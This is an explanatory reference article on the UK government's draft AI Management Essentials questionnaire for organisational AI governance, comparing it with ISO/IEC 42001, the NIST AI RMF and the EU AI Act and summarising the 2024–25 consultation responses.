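# AI Management Essentials: the UK government's draft self-assessment tool for AI governance

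## What was AI Management Essentials, and why was it proposed?

AI Management Essentials (AIME) was a draft questionnaire that organisations could use to check how they manage the artificial intelligence they build, sell or use. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AI policy, wrote it mainly for small firms and opened a public consultation on it on 6 November 2024. DSIT never finished the tool. In February 2026, it announced in the government response to its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* that it would not publish the tool. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026.

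### Management systems and assurance

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), the consultation document that contains the draft, defines an AI management system as the set of "governance elements and activities" that support an organisation's decisions about developing and using AI. These include policies, objectives and processes, so the term does not refer to a piece of software. A recruitment agency that keeps a list of the AI tools its staff use, makes someone responsible for them and has a complaints procedure already has the beginnings of an AI management system.

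AIME was part of a wider activity called AI assurance, which borrows the word "assurance" from accountancy. The UK government's beginner's guide, *Introduction to AI assurance* (February 2024), divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. An organisation first gathers information on how an AI system performs and how people manage it. It then judges the risks and impacts, for instance against benchmarks in a standard or a regulator's guidelines. Finally, it reports its findings, perhaps in an internal dashboard or a public statement, and in the longer term through certification. Assurance can cover a set of training data, a model, a finished system, or the governance around them.

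Assuring a company's governance of AI is different from assuring its AI products. One example in the *Introduction* concerns a company that has built an AI system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor tests the product using data from the company and finds that it is more likely to pass candidates who live in a certain area, which may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. AIME would have asked the same company whether it had a clear definition of fairness and a mechanism for detecting unfair outcomes. The company could truthfully answer yes to both while its system still favoured candidates from that area. A good process makes it more likely that somebody notices the problem, but it does not show that the system is fair. DSIT acknowledged this limit in the *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), which confines the tool to organisational processes and excludes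 AI products and services.

AIME was also a self-assessment, in which an organisation would answer questions about its own practice with no outside check. This is a recognised form of assurance, and DSIT's later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes the firms that develop and deploy AI among those who can carry it out. But the *Introduction* directs organisations that want to demonstrate good internal governance to a more demanding process, a conformity assessment by an accredited independent body against a published standard. According to the same guide, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance". By that test AIME was close to advice, because although DSIT drew the questions from standards, nobody would have measured the answers against one.

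### Why DSIT wanted it

DSIT said it proposed AIME because standards and frameworks for managing AI had multiplied faster than firms could absorb them. Its contacts with industry suggested that many organisations did not know which documents applied to them or how to start using them. It thought the problem was worst for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and start-ups, which have little time or specialist knowledge. AIME would condense the main principles into a tool that a firm could work through on its own.

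DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report on the UK assurance market published on the same day as the draft, provides some evidence for this. DSIT had commissioned a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulation, and 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of both the UK's regulatory approach and those of other countries. Nearly all respondents (98%) were familiar with risk assessments, but far fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or model cards (37%), which are short documents describing what a model does and where it fails. These figures support the claim that businesses were confused. The claim that small firms struggled most is probably true, but DSIT did not quantify it. The survey figures do not separate small firms from large ones, so that claim rests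 on DSIT's conversations with industry and on common sense.

DSIT had announced the idea nine months earlier, on 6 February 2024, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper. The white paper, published in March 2023, set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, without a new AI statute. Under this approach, a firm knows roughly what outcome the government wants but much less about how to achieve it. DSIT looked to assurance techniques and technical standards to fill that gap.

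In the two-sentence announcement, DSIT said it would launch an "AI Management Essentials scheme" later that year, setting a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI products and services. From the outset, it also planned to consult on making the scheme mandatory in public procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies. DSIT repeated the plan the same month in its input to the Committee on Standards in Public Life (2024), which also traced the announcement to the white paper response. The Committee, a public body concerned with ethical standards in government, had recommended in 2020 that the state use its buying power to hold private AI suppliers to public standards.

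By November, after a general election and a change of government, the commitment had weakened. DSIT said in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* that it was "looking to embed" the tool in procurement policy in the medium term, but in the guidance to the draft it mentioned only future "opportunities to explore" the idea. The tool had also changed from a minimum standard for sellers of AI to a starting point for anyone who develops, provides or uses the technology. DSIT gave no reason for this change in either document. Some of AIME's later trouble stems from the change, because suppliers being tested and beginners learning the basics need different questions.

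The project also had a commercial purpose. Economists working for DSIT estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK and contributing about £1.01 billion in gross value added. They estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The number of specialist companies had risen from 17 in a 2023 count to 84. DSIT wanted the market to grow further, and concluded that demand was weak partly because firms deploying AI did not understand the risks or how assurance could address them.

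To increase demand for AI assurance, DSIT proposed an AI Assurance Platform, a single website that would gather existing guidance and host a new "AI Essentials" toolkit, starting with AIME. DSIT compared the toolkit to Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic cyber security, although Cyber Essentials leads to a certificate and AIME would not. For the rest of the market, DSIT proposed a roadmap for independent assurance providers, joint research with the government's AI Safety Institute, and a tool to translate terms between different countries' frameworks.

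AIME was meant for organisations other than the companies building the most powerful AI models. The new government intended to set binding requirements for those companies, and the OECD was preparing a separate reporting framework for them to accompany the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

### Users and planned contents

Any organisation that developed, supplied or used AI as part of its normal business could have used the tool, whatever its sector. The main audience was SMEs and start-ups. A larger company could have completed the questionnaire separately for each division, department or subsidiary.

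DSIT wanted the questions answered by one or more people with a broad view of the organisation's governance. A chief technology officer or software engineer might answer the technical questions, and DSIT suggested involving an AI ethics officer or HR business manager if the firm had one. A ten-person start-up rarely has either role, and the guidance allows for that, but the job titles suggest that the questions required a wide range of knowledge.

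Using the tool would be voluntary, and completing the questionnaire would not earn a certificate or amount to compliance with any of the frameworks the tool was based on. DSIT promised only that a firm would be "better positioned for a foundational level of compliance" with them.

The finished tool was to have three parts:

- a multiple-choice questionnaire, in ten sections under the headings of internal processes, managing risks and communication;
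- a rating for each section, calculated from the answers, to give the firm a quick view of the state of its management system;
- a set of recommended actions, also generated from the answers.

The questionnaire was the only part of the tool that DSIT published. DSIT intended to develop the ratings and recommendations after the consultation, and there is no public record of how it would have weighted the answers or what it would have told a firm that did badly. The recommendations were arguably the useful part for a business with no governance specialist, because a list of "no" answers shows what a firm lacks but gives very little indication of what to do first. One passage in the guidance confusingly describes the tool as already providing practical actions for improvement, which DSIT had yet to develop.

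### The three source frameworks

DSIT based the questions on an international standard, a set of American guidelines and a European law. It chose them partly so that work a firm did for AIME would also make sense under other countries' regimes.

The standards bodies ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published **ISO/IEC 42001** in December 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which follow the same cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting as the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls, or specific safeguards, under nine objectives in the standard's Annex A. An organisation must assess its risks and, where a system could have a high impact on individuals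 or society, those impacts too. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against the standard. A certificate typically lasts three years and requires an audit every year, which is a lot of work for a small company.

**The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF)**, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture, "map" covers what a system is for and what might go wrong, "measure" covers analysing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. NIST explains that governing applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system at a particular point in its life. The framework describes outcomes and leaves the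 choice of method to the user. In July 2024, a few months before the AIME consultation, NIST added a companion document on generative AI with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions, which a small firm might have struggled to work through.

**The EU AI Act** is binding law, in force since 1 August 2024. A firm's duties depend on the risk of the use and the firm's role, such as provider (which puts a system on the market) or deployer (which uses it). The Act bans a few practices. It places heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. It requires transparency for some lower-risk systems and leaves most others alone. It can apply to UK firms that place systems on the EU market.

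The Act's timetable has changed since DSIT worked from it. EU lawmakers originally scheduled most of the remaining provisions, including high-risk duties, for August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 gave businesses more time, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 and the main transparency rules since August 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

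Dhiman argues that these documents differ in legal force, in what they govern and in what they mean by risk, so the popular tables matching a clause of one to an article of another can mislead. ISO/IEC 42001 is about the organisation, as AIME was. The AI Act is about particular systems and the parties responsible for them, so its duties are harder to turn into general questions about how a company runs itself.

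### How DSIT drafted the questions

DSIT began with a literature review of standards and frameworks, from which it selected three texts. It used thematic analysis to find the themes and principles they shared, then condensed these into questions that an organisation could answer about itself. During the year before the consultation, it tested and revised a prototype in three pilots with industry organisations. Three workshops followed, one with regulators and policymakers, one with government departments and one with SMEs reached through the trade association techUK.

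The consultation documents do not report the pilots' results, the participants' names, number or size, or what DSIT changed in response. DSIT wrote only that the time needed to complete the questionnaire would vary with a firm's expertise and existing governance. Of the workshops, only the last explicitly involved small firms. When the consultation opened, DSIT had published no evidence that a start-up with no governance staff could complete the questionnaire unaided, although such firms were the ones it most wanted to help.

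## What does the questionnaire ask, and how does it compare with the frameworks behind it?

DSIT's consultation draft has 54 numbered questions in ten sections. The table below summarises each section and gives its nearest counterpart in the three source frameworks. DSIT published no mapping, so the last three columns are this reference's own reading. The ISO column follows the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. The NIST column draws on a NIST-hosted comparison of NIST's framework with the final draft of the ISO standard. Most of the AI Act references come from Dhiman. Codes beginning with "A" are controls in the ISO standard's Annex A.

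| Section | What DSIT asks | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal processes** | | | | |
| 1. AI system record | Does the firm keep a record of its AI systems, how complete is it, and do suppliers provide documents for it? | A.4.2 | Govern 1.6 | No general duty to keep an inventory; some high-risk systems go into an EU database (Art. 49) |
| 2. AI policy | Is there a policy that all staff can see, with help on suitable uses and clear roles? | 5.2, A.2.2–A.2.4, A.3.2 | Govern 1.2, 2.1 | Quality management by providers of high-risk systems (Art. 17) |
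| 3. Fairness | Where AI directly affects individuals, has the firm defined fairness, and does it detect and correct unfairness? | No separate control; a suggested objective under A.6.1.2 and A.9.3 | Measure 2.11 | Only through bias in data (Art. 10) |
| **Managing risks** | | | | |
| 4. Impact assessment | Does the firm assess, document and communicate effects on people, society and the environment? | 6.1.4, A.5.2–A.5.5 | Map 1.1, 5.1; Govern 4.2 | Fundamental rights impact assessment by some deployers, mainly public bodies (Art. 27) |
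| 5. Risk assessment | Does the firm assess risks, monitor systems, repair failures and know when to stop using a system? | 6.1.2, 8.2, A.6.2.6 | Map 1.5; Measure 2.4; Manage 1.2, 2.4 | Risk management (Art. 9) |
| 6. Data management | If the firm trains AI, does it document the data and check its quality? | A.7.2–A.7.6 | Map 2.3 | Data governance (Art. 10) |
| 7. Bias mitigation | Does the firm act on bias in training data, including data used by its suppliers? | A.7.4, A.10.3 | Measure 2.11; Manage 3.1 | Data governance (Art. 10) |
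| 8. Data protection | Does the firm secure data, handle breaches and assess high-risk uses of personal data? | No separate control; guidance under A.7.2 | Measure 2.7, 2.10 | Cybersecurity (Art. 15); link to data protection law (Art. 26(9)) |
| **Communication** | | | | |
| 9. Issue reporting | Can staff, users and outsiders report problems, and does the firm respond? | A.3.3, A.8.3 | Measure 3.3; Manage 4.3 | Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents (Arts 72–73) |
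| 10. Third party communication | Has the firm worked out what documentation different groups need, and does it provide it? | A.6.2.7, A.8.2, A.8.5 | Map 2.2; Govern 4.2 | Documentation and transparency (Arts 11, 13, 50) |

Of the frameworks behind it, the questionnaire most closely resembles ISO/IEC 42001. In several places the wording is so similar that DSIT almost certainly took it from the standard. Question 5.2.1, for example, is about whether risk assessments produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", a phrase that also appears in clause 6.1.2. The questions on people's "life opportunities", on confidential reporting and on monitoring for "general errors and failures" also follow the standard's guidance closely.

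Section 8 draws more on UK data protection law than on any of the three frameworks. DSIT refers users to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, and in section 9 it uses the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach as a rule of thumb for answering complaints about AI. Some answers therefore matter much more than others. Skipping a data protection impact assessment for a high-risk use may be illegal, whereas reviewing an AI policy only every two years at worst leaves it out of date.

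### Statements, scales and skip rules

Each section opens with a first-person statement of good practice, such as "We effectively manage any risks caused by our AI systems". This statement describes the goal, and users answer only the questions beneath it, which are meant to show how close the firm has come. The questions sometimes match the statement only loosely. Section 8 opens with a commitment to data protection "by design and default", but four of its five questions are about security and data breaches. Only the question on impact assessments touches on what a firm does before it starts using a system.

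Twenty-nine questions take a yes or no. Another 19 offer "yes, for all", "yes, for some" or "not for any", so that a firm with several AI systems can report differences between them. Three questions about how often a firm reviews something offer twice a year or more, once a year, or less than once a year. They have no "never" option, so a firm that has never reviewed its policy gives the same answer as one that reviews it every 18 months. The remaining three questions use variants such as "always" and "sometimes".

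DSIT did not always pick the most useful scale. Question 5.3.1, on whether a firm monitors all its AI systems for errors, allows only a yes or no, so a firm that monitors nine systems out of ten has to give the same answer as one that monitors none.

The draft also has thirteen skip rules. Most let a firm skip follow-up questions about something it has said it lacks. Two depend on what the firm does with AI. Firms that don't train or adapt their own systems skip most of section 6, and firms whose AI has no direct impact on individuals skip most of section 3. DSIT suggested reading "direct impact" broadly to include decisions about people, any processing of personal data, and systems such as chatbots whose output affects their users, so a shop with a customer service chatbot would have to say how it defines fairness.

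### A recruitment firm fills in the form

A hypothetical recruitment firm with 20 staff buys a service for ranking CVs. It has an AI policy and records personal data breaches. It trains no models and has no records of the data behind the vendor's service. It has no record of its AI systems, no definition of fairness, no impact or risk assessment, no process for repairing failures, no channel for reporting problems, and no list of the documentation people need.

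| Section | Questions | Firm answers | Why it skips the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI system record | 5 | 1 | No system record |
| 2. AI policy | 5 | 5 | |
| 3. Fairness | 5 | 2 | No definition of fairness |
| 4. Impact assessment | 5 | 3 | No impact assessment |
| 5. Risk assessment | 9 | 5 | No risk assessment or repair process |
| 6. Data management | 6 | 2 | Trains no models |
| 7. Bias mitigation | 4 | 3 | No records of the vendor's training data |
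| 8. Data protection | 5 | 5 | |
| 9. Issue reporting | 6 | 4 | No reporting channel |
| 10. Third party communication | 4 | 2 | No list of required documentation |
| **Total** | **54** | **32** | |

A competitor that used the same service and had everything in place would answer 50 questions. The skip rules save a badly prepared firm some time, but they also hide the most instructive part of the form. The less prepared firm would skip the four follow-up questions in section 1, which describe what a good system record involves, so DSIT's recommendations would have had to include that information.

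The 22 skipped questions would also complicate any score. Only four of them, the section 6 questions on training data, are irrelevant to the firm. It skips the other 18 because it lacks something it arguably should have.

If DSIT had scored firms on the share of good answers among the questions they answered, this firm would have scored at most 19 out of 30, or 63%. Two of its 32 answers (3.1 and 6.1) only establish which questions apply, and at least 11 of the 30 about its practice are "no" or "not for any". Counting the 18 gaps covered by questions it skipped as failures would lower the maximum to 19 out of 48, or 40%. Both figures are generous, because they assume that a firm with no reporting channel handles reports well.

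DSIT planned a rating for each section, where the same problem could put firms in the wrong order. If a full answer earned one point and "for some" earned half, a firm with good answers to 7.1 and 7.4 but no records of its vendors' training data would score two out of three in section 7, or 67%. A second firm might give the same good answers and have records for some of its systems, but do nothing with them. Having records means it must answer one more question, on which it would earn nothing, so it would score 2.5 out of four, or 63%. The second firm would get the lower rating even though it knows more about its suppliers. DSIT could have avoided this by counting a question as a "no" when a firm skipped it because it lacked the practice, and leaving out only the questions that did not apply.

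### Faults in the draft

The skip rule in section 7 has a more practical fault. Question 7.2 is about whether a buyer has records of the "full extent" of the data used to train a bought-in system. A firm with no such records skips question 7.3, on due diligence for bias. But DSIT's explanation of due diligence includes asking the vendor for bias audit results, which a buyer can do without seeing the training data. For the recruitment firm, requesting those results may be the most useful step in the section.

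Section 9 has the opposite problem. A firm without a reporting channel skips the questions about anonymity and about who deals with concerns, but then has to say whether its reporting procedures are "meaningfully transparent", even though it has none. Similarly, a firm that has said it does no risk assessments still reaches question 5.6, on whether it plans to update its risk assessment process.

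Some questions needed a "not applicable" option. Question 7.2 begins "If you procure", but a company that builds all its own AI cannot answer that it procures nothing. The nearest option is "not for any", which makes the company look negligent.

Question 5.1 mistakenly directs firms that assess the risks of all or some of their systems back to 5.1. DSIT presumably meant 5.2.1. Somebody working on paper would guess this, but software that followed the instruction would loop. The same error appears in the web version, *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, marked as updated on 6 February 2026.

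The web version also has a question that the PDF lacks, on "universal human rights", in the impact assessment section. This brings the total to 55 and the recruitment firm's share to 33. The ISO guidance lists human rights at the same point, between people's wellbeing and society, so the PDF probably omits the question by mistake. DSIT did not explain the difference in either version.

An editor could fix all these faults quickly. They matter mainly because they remained after DSIT had run three pilots and three workshops, and because the ratings and recommendations would have depended on the routing.

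### What the shortening lost

Four requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 have no real equivalent in AIME. The Bureau of Indian Standards text obliges an organisation to:

- make sure that people whose work affects its AI are competent, and keep evidence of this (clause 7.2);
- carry out internal audits at planned intervals, using impartial auditors (clause 9.2);
- have top management review the whole management system (clause 9.3);
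- find the cause of any failure to meet the requirements, act on it and check that the action worked (clause 10.2).

AIME comes close to covering some of these, with questions on how often a firm reviews its policy and its system record, on processes for repairing failures, and on documenting the results of investigations. But a firm can repair the same fault repeatedly without looking for the cause, and a director can approve a new version of the policy without asking whether anyone follows it. Most of what DSIT dropped comes from the part of the standard on checking and correcting. A firm that completed AIME would know what it had set up but have little evidence of whether any of it worked.

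Leaving out internal audit was reasonable for a beginners' tool, since 20 people who all work together will struggle to find an impartial auditor among themselves. That reason doesn't apply to competence, which the tool also leaves out. A question on whether staff had training for the AI they use would have taken a few seconds to answer, and the NIST framework has an item on this (Govern 2.2).

AIME also omits human oversight, which all three source frameworks include. The ISO guidance suggests human reviewers with the authority to override an AI system's decisions, and the NIST framework calls for organisations to define and document their oversight processes (Map 3.5). For a CV-ranking service, it matters a great deal whether a recruiter ever looks at the low-ranked candidates and can overrule the ranking, but none of AIME's 54 questions covers this.

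The AI Act lost more than the other frameworks when DSIT adapted it for AIME, because the Act's duties vary by use and role and DSIT put nearly the same questions to everyone. The questions are the same for a CV ranker as for a spam filter, apart from those on fairness, and none of them establishes whether the Act bans a use.

If the recruitment firm had its office in Dublin, the EU AI Act would treat the CV ranker as a high-risk system, the vendor as its provider and the firm as its deployer. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the Act would require the firm to follow the vendor's instructions for using the service, put competent and trained people in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. AIME has no direct question on any of these duties. It does have a question about the vendor's training data, which the Act makes mainly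 the provider's responsibility. The firm could therefore do badly on AIME because of something that is mainly its vendor's legal responsibility, without learning about its own duties.

This was partly the result of keeping the form short and usable in every sector. DSIT could still have kept some of the Act's logic by first asking what each system is for and whether the firm built or bought it.

### What a rating might have needed

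An earlier questionnaire gives some idea of what DSIT's missing rating would have involved. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turned the NIST framework into a maturity model, a tool for judging how far an organisation has developed its practices. The model has 60 statements under nine topics. The statements all begin with "we", and one is that the firm regularly evaluates and documents bias. Evaluators can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they skip stages of its life that a system has not yet reached.

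The scoring depends on three measures, which the evaluator marks as low, medium or high:

- **coverage**, or how much of what NIST recommends the firm actually does;
- **robustness**, which includes whether the work is regular, follows a set policy and has trained staff and enough money;
- **input diversity**, or how wide a range of people inside and outside the firm contribute.

A low mark is worth one point, a medium two and a high three. A total of three points gives a score of 1, four or five points give 2, six or seven give 3, eight give 4 and nine give 5. The evaluator must give evidence for each score and can mark a statement as not applicable.

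Suppose a better-run recruitment firm has trained staff who test its CV ranker for bias every quarter (high robustness), but they look at only some of the risks NIST lists (medium coverage) and never consult applicants (low input diversity). The firm would get six points and a score of 3. On AIME's fairness questions, however, it could choose "yes, for all" and "twice a year or more" without any sign that it had room to improve.

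Dotan and colleagues also average the scores for each of NIST's four functions. They suggest that a firm with a high score for "govern" and low scores elsewhere may have policies it doesn't carry out. They cite research on large companies in 2022, in which 76% reported AI ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% keeping a log of incidents. The 20-person recruitment firm has the same profile, since it has a policy but does very little to carry it out. DSIT's plan to rate each section separately would have made this gap easier to see than a single total, because the firm could get full marks for section 2 and nothing for section 1.

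AIME is worse at assessing firms that have good practices but no written policy. One start-up told the researchers it feared losing credit because it had not written its AI ethics processes into company-wide policies, even though it was carrying them out. A firm without a policy skips the rest of section 2, including the question on whether roles and responsibilities are clear, so it gets no credit for having settled them informally. DSIT aimed AIME mainly at small firms, which are the most likely to work this way.

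The maturity model has its own serious weakness because it relies on judgement. Its creators expected evaluators' scores to vary widely, and had tried it only in consultations and dry runs with a convenience sample that included start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts. They also warned that using it as a checklist could give false assurance. AIME's fixed answers would have been quicker and more consistent for a firm with no specialist, but they required no evidence. Asking the user to name the document or person behind each "yes" would have been an easy improvement, and would have made it harder for a firm to overrate itself.

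## What did the consultation find, including on government purchasing?

DSIT consulted on AIME from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025. Anyone could answer some or all of the consultation's 16 questions, in an online survey or by email. DSIT analysed 65 responses, 61 from the survey and four by email, and grouped the open answers by theme. According to the UK Government, respondents included businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services.

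The respondents chose to take part, so they probably knew and cared more about AI governance than the average small firm. DSIT reported their views in phrases such as "most" and "the vast majority", without percentages. It also didn't separate the answers of small firms, AIME's main audience, from everyone else's, so readers can't tell whether small firms liked the tool as much as the professional bodies did. One response could represent many people. The law firm Cripps, for example, pooled the views of 49 participants from international companies, educational institutions and small businesses, about half of them qualified lawyers.

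Several organisations published their own submissions, which contain reasons and examples that DSIT left out of its summary.

### Support and suggested changes

DSIT reported that the vast majority of respondents found AIME valuable and its structure sensible. Apparently, even more supported DSIT's plan to turn the questionnaire into an interactive decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. In *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, CIPD, the professional body for human resources, called the draft clear and easy to understand.

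*AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a couple of small firms that had never thought of having an AI policy, but that the draft tool quickly led to consider one. DSIT was hoping for this kind of effect, though this example is small.

The main complaints were about technical language and subjective questions. ICAEW pointed out that DSIT had defined "AI system" but not AI itself, and that many small firms can't distinguish AI from other automation. Vendors make this harder by building AI into their products without saying so, or by marketing ordinary software as AI. Responsible AI UK (2025), a research network, added that companies often know their AI tools by other names, such as automated fraud detection. A firm in this position would struggle to answer even the first question, on whether it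 keeps a record of its AI systems.

Respondents also wanted separate routes through the questionnaire, depending on a firm's size and how it uses AI. Almost all participants in the Cripps group agreed that it should start with questions about what kind of organisation was answering and which systems it used. One thought DSIT's middle ground was "too burdensome for beginners and too basic for developers".

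According to DSIT, the main gaps were in monitoring AI after deployment and in staff skills. *BCS' Response* (Penketh, 2025) compiles the views of six members of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. One of them, the AI researcher Adrian Hopgood, thought the sections on data and bias assumed that decision-makers understood how AI works, and suggested adding questions about their training and experience. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (2025) also wanted a question on staff training. Its more detailed comments are hard to use because they refer to sections, "Ethical AI" and "Bias and Fairness", that the draft doesn't have.

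DSIT's summary did not mention two gaps that others had identified, human oversight and intellectual property. Some Cripps participants wanted a question on human oversight, as did CIPL (2025), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies. All the Cripps participants wanted AIME to cover intellectual property.

### Disagreements

DSIT reported mixed views on whether AIME was too much work for small firms. CIPL thought it was written in plain language and easy to use, apart from a few questions. Responsible AI UK didn't find it burdensome, because many of the questions resemble those in data protection risk assessments.

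The BCS members disagreed about the tool. Steve Sands, a security consultant, and Alan Brown, a professor of digital economy, thought it was manageable. Gill Ringland said the chief executive of a small firm is often also its technology officer and HR manager, and would give the questionnaire low priority because it isn't clear what completing it would achieve. Luke Farley, who runs an AI consultancy, thought the name would lead small business owners to expect help with adopting AI rather than the compliance list they would get.

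ICAEW's response was the most negative. Small firms that had tried the questionnaire told ICAEW that completing it properly would be difficult and unrealistic, and they doubted that the benefits were worth the effort. Some said businesses might decide not to use AI at all. ICAEW did not say how many firms had tried the questionnaire, but its response deserves more weight than CIPL's or Responsible AI UK's, because those two were judging the burden on other people's behalf.

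| Respondent | Is AIME too much for small firms? | Would requiring it of government suppliers harm competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Penketh, for BCS | Members disagree | Members disagree |
| ICAEW | Yes, as drafted | Yes |
| CIPL | No, apart from a few questions | It could, so the requirement should depend on risk |
| Responsible AI UK | No | No |
| Cripps | Generally no, but parts are unrealistic | It could, but the idea is good overall |
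| The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland | It could be | Yes |
| CIPD | Clear and easy to understand | Small firms would need more support |

Most Cripps participants thought the tool's yes-or-no questions were too simple and easy to abuse, since a firm with an excellent AI policy and a firm with an incoherent one would both answer yes. A sizeable minority wanted to keep them because they thought it mattered more that beginners used the tool at all. Other respondents suggested adding the answers "in progress" (Sands) or "not applicable" and "I don't know" (ICAEW), or a box for notes (CIPL).

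With more answer options, a rating could still have ranked firms in the wrong order. In an example from Cripps, a firm that takes one step against bias in the few systems it uses can answer "yes, for all", while a firm with a whole set of measures covering most of its systems has to answer "yes, for some".

Some respondents told DSIT that the data protection questions were too generic and covered things firms should already be doing under UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Others wanted more questions. CIPL suggested asking whether a firm has a legal basis for processing personal data and where its training data comes from. Cripps participants made both complaints, saying that several existing questions weren't specific to AI and that basics such as lawfulness and keeping data to a minimum were missing. The complaints are compatible because DSIT had concentrated on security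 and breaches at the expense of the problems AI adds.

Fairness caused the most confusion. CIPL wanted to move the questions on bias into the fairness section, whereas Responsible AI UK thought it important to assess the two separately. Cripps participants distinguished bias from fairness by who is responsible. A firm can use an unbiased system unfairly, and a firm with careful checks can still harm people because the vendor trained the system on biased data. ICAEW's small firms had difficulty defining fairness for software that reads invoices or chases clients for information.

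### AI bought from vendors

Most small firms buy AI rather than build it, as ICAEW noted, so some of the hardest questions were about things only the vendor knows. The clearest example is question 7.2, on records of the "full extent" of a vendor's training data. CIPL thought few firms could answer yes, because many vendors don't publish comprehensive documentation of that data.

CIPL made a partial exception for providers of large language models (LLMs). It said they generally do publish such documents, though perhaps not to the standard in the question. Responsible AI UK was much less positive about LLMs. It cited a research centre that helps build AI tools for European law enforcement agencies. In the centre's experience, developers using LLMs could not show a lack of bias because they could not find out enough about the training data. Both accounts may be accurate, since a provider can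 publish a long document about a model and still leave out what a police force would need to know.

The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents English councils, and three partner organisations said in *DSIT Consultation* that councils often struggle to get information from large vendors because a few vendors dominate the market. A 20-person recruitment firm, with less buying power, would have little chance of getting information that a council can't.

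Cripps participants concluded that questions 7.2 and 7.3 were unrealistic for small firms and unlikely to show whether a firm manages AI responsibly. They were right about 7.2, which mostly measures how open the vendor is, but too harsh on 7.3, since a buyer can still request bias audit results. The participants also noticed that the section on reporting problems does not ask whether a buyer has a way to pass complaints on to the developer. DSIT should have included this question, because a buyer can record a complaint about a system, but often only the developer can fix the problem.

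CIPL suggested removing "full extent" so that a summary of the data would be enough, or asking only whether the firm had reviewed whatever documentation was available. ICAEW wanted vendors to do more of the work, by giving customers either their own AIME answers or an independent report on how they manage AI. The independent report seems the best of these options, because the vendor already has the information and could pay for one assessment instead of answering the same questions from every customer.

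Evidence from finance suggests that larger businesses have the same problem. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate financial firms, ran a survey for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey was open to all firms until the end of July (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), and the regulators published the results on 26 October (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026).

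Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, a figure also reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised a *Financial Times* story.

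About 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported. The published figures concern understanding in general, so they don't directly show whether firms could have answered question 7.2. They still support the respondents' complaint, because three-quarters of the firms did not claim to know their vendors' systems well, even though regulated financial firms tend to have more specialist staff than AIME's intended users. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), third parties accounted for a third of AI uses. That figure covers all uses, while the 53% covers only the most important systems, so the difference doesn't show growth.

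A weakness of CIPL's proposed rewording is that a firm could answer yes after reading the vendor's documents and believing them. It would still be relying on the vendor's word, as most of the financial firms in the survey do.

### The plan to require AIME from government suppliers

DSIT also consulted on building AIME into public procurement. Suppliers of AI products and services would have had to complete the tool and demonstrate baseline processes for managing AI responsibly. DSIT did not specify which contracts this would cover or what would count as a baseline. Cripps participants couldn't tell how much weight buyers would give to the answers.

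DSIT reported that an overwhelming majority of respondents agreed the requirement would be a strong incentive to adopt good practices. DSIT had asked whether the requirement would work as an incentive and whether it would harm competition, but not whether to introduce it, so agreement about the incentive doesn't necessarily mean support for the requirement. ICAEW, for example, agreed about the incentive but warned that small firms would lose contracts to bigger ones.

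The LGA made the fullest case in favour. The expertise of purchasing teams varies widely between councils, and existing voluntary codes give them little assurance about vendors. The LGA wanted AIME to be mandatory across the public sector and to apply to large technology companies as well as small ones. Cripps participants supported the idea on balance, partly because it would make suppliers more open about their AI and hold them all to similar minimum standards.

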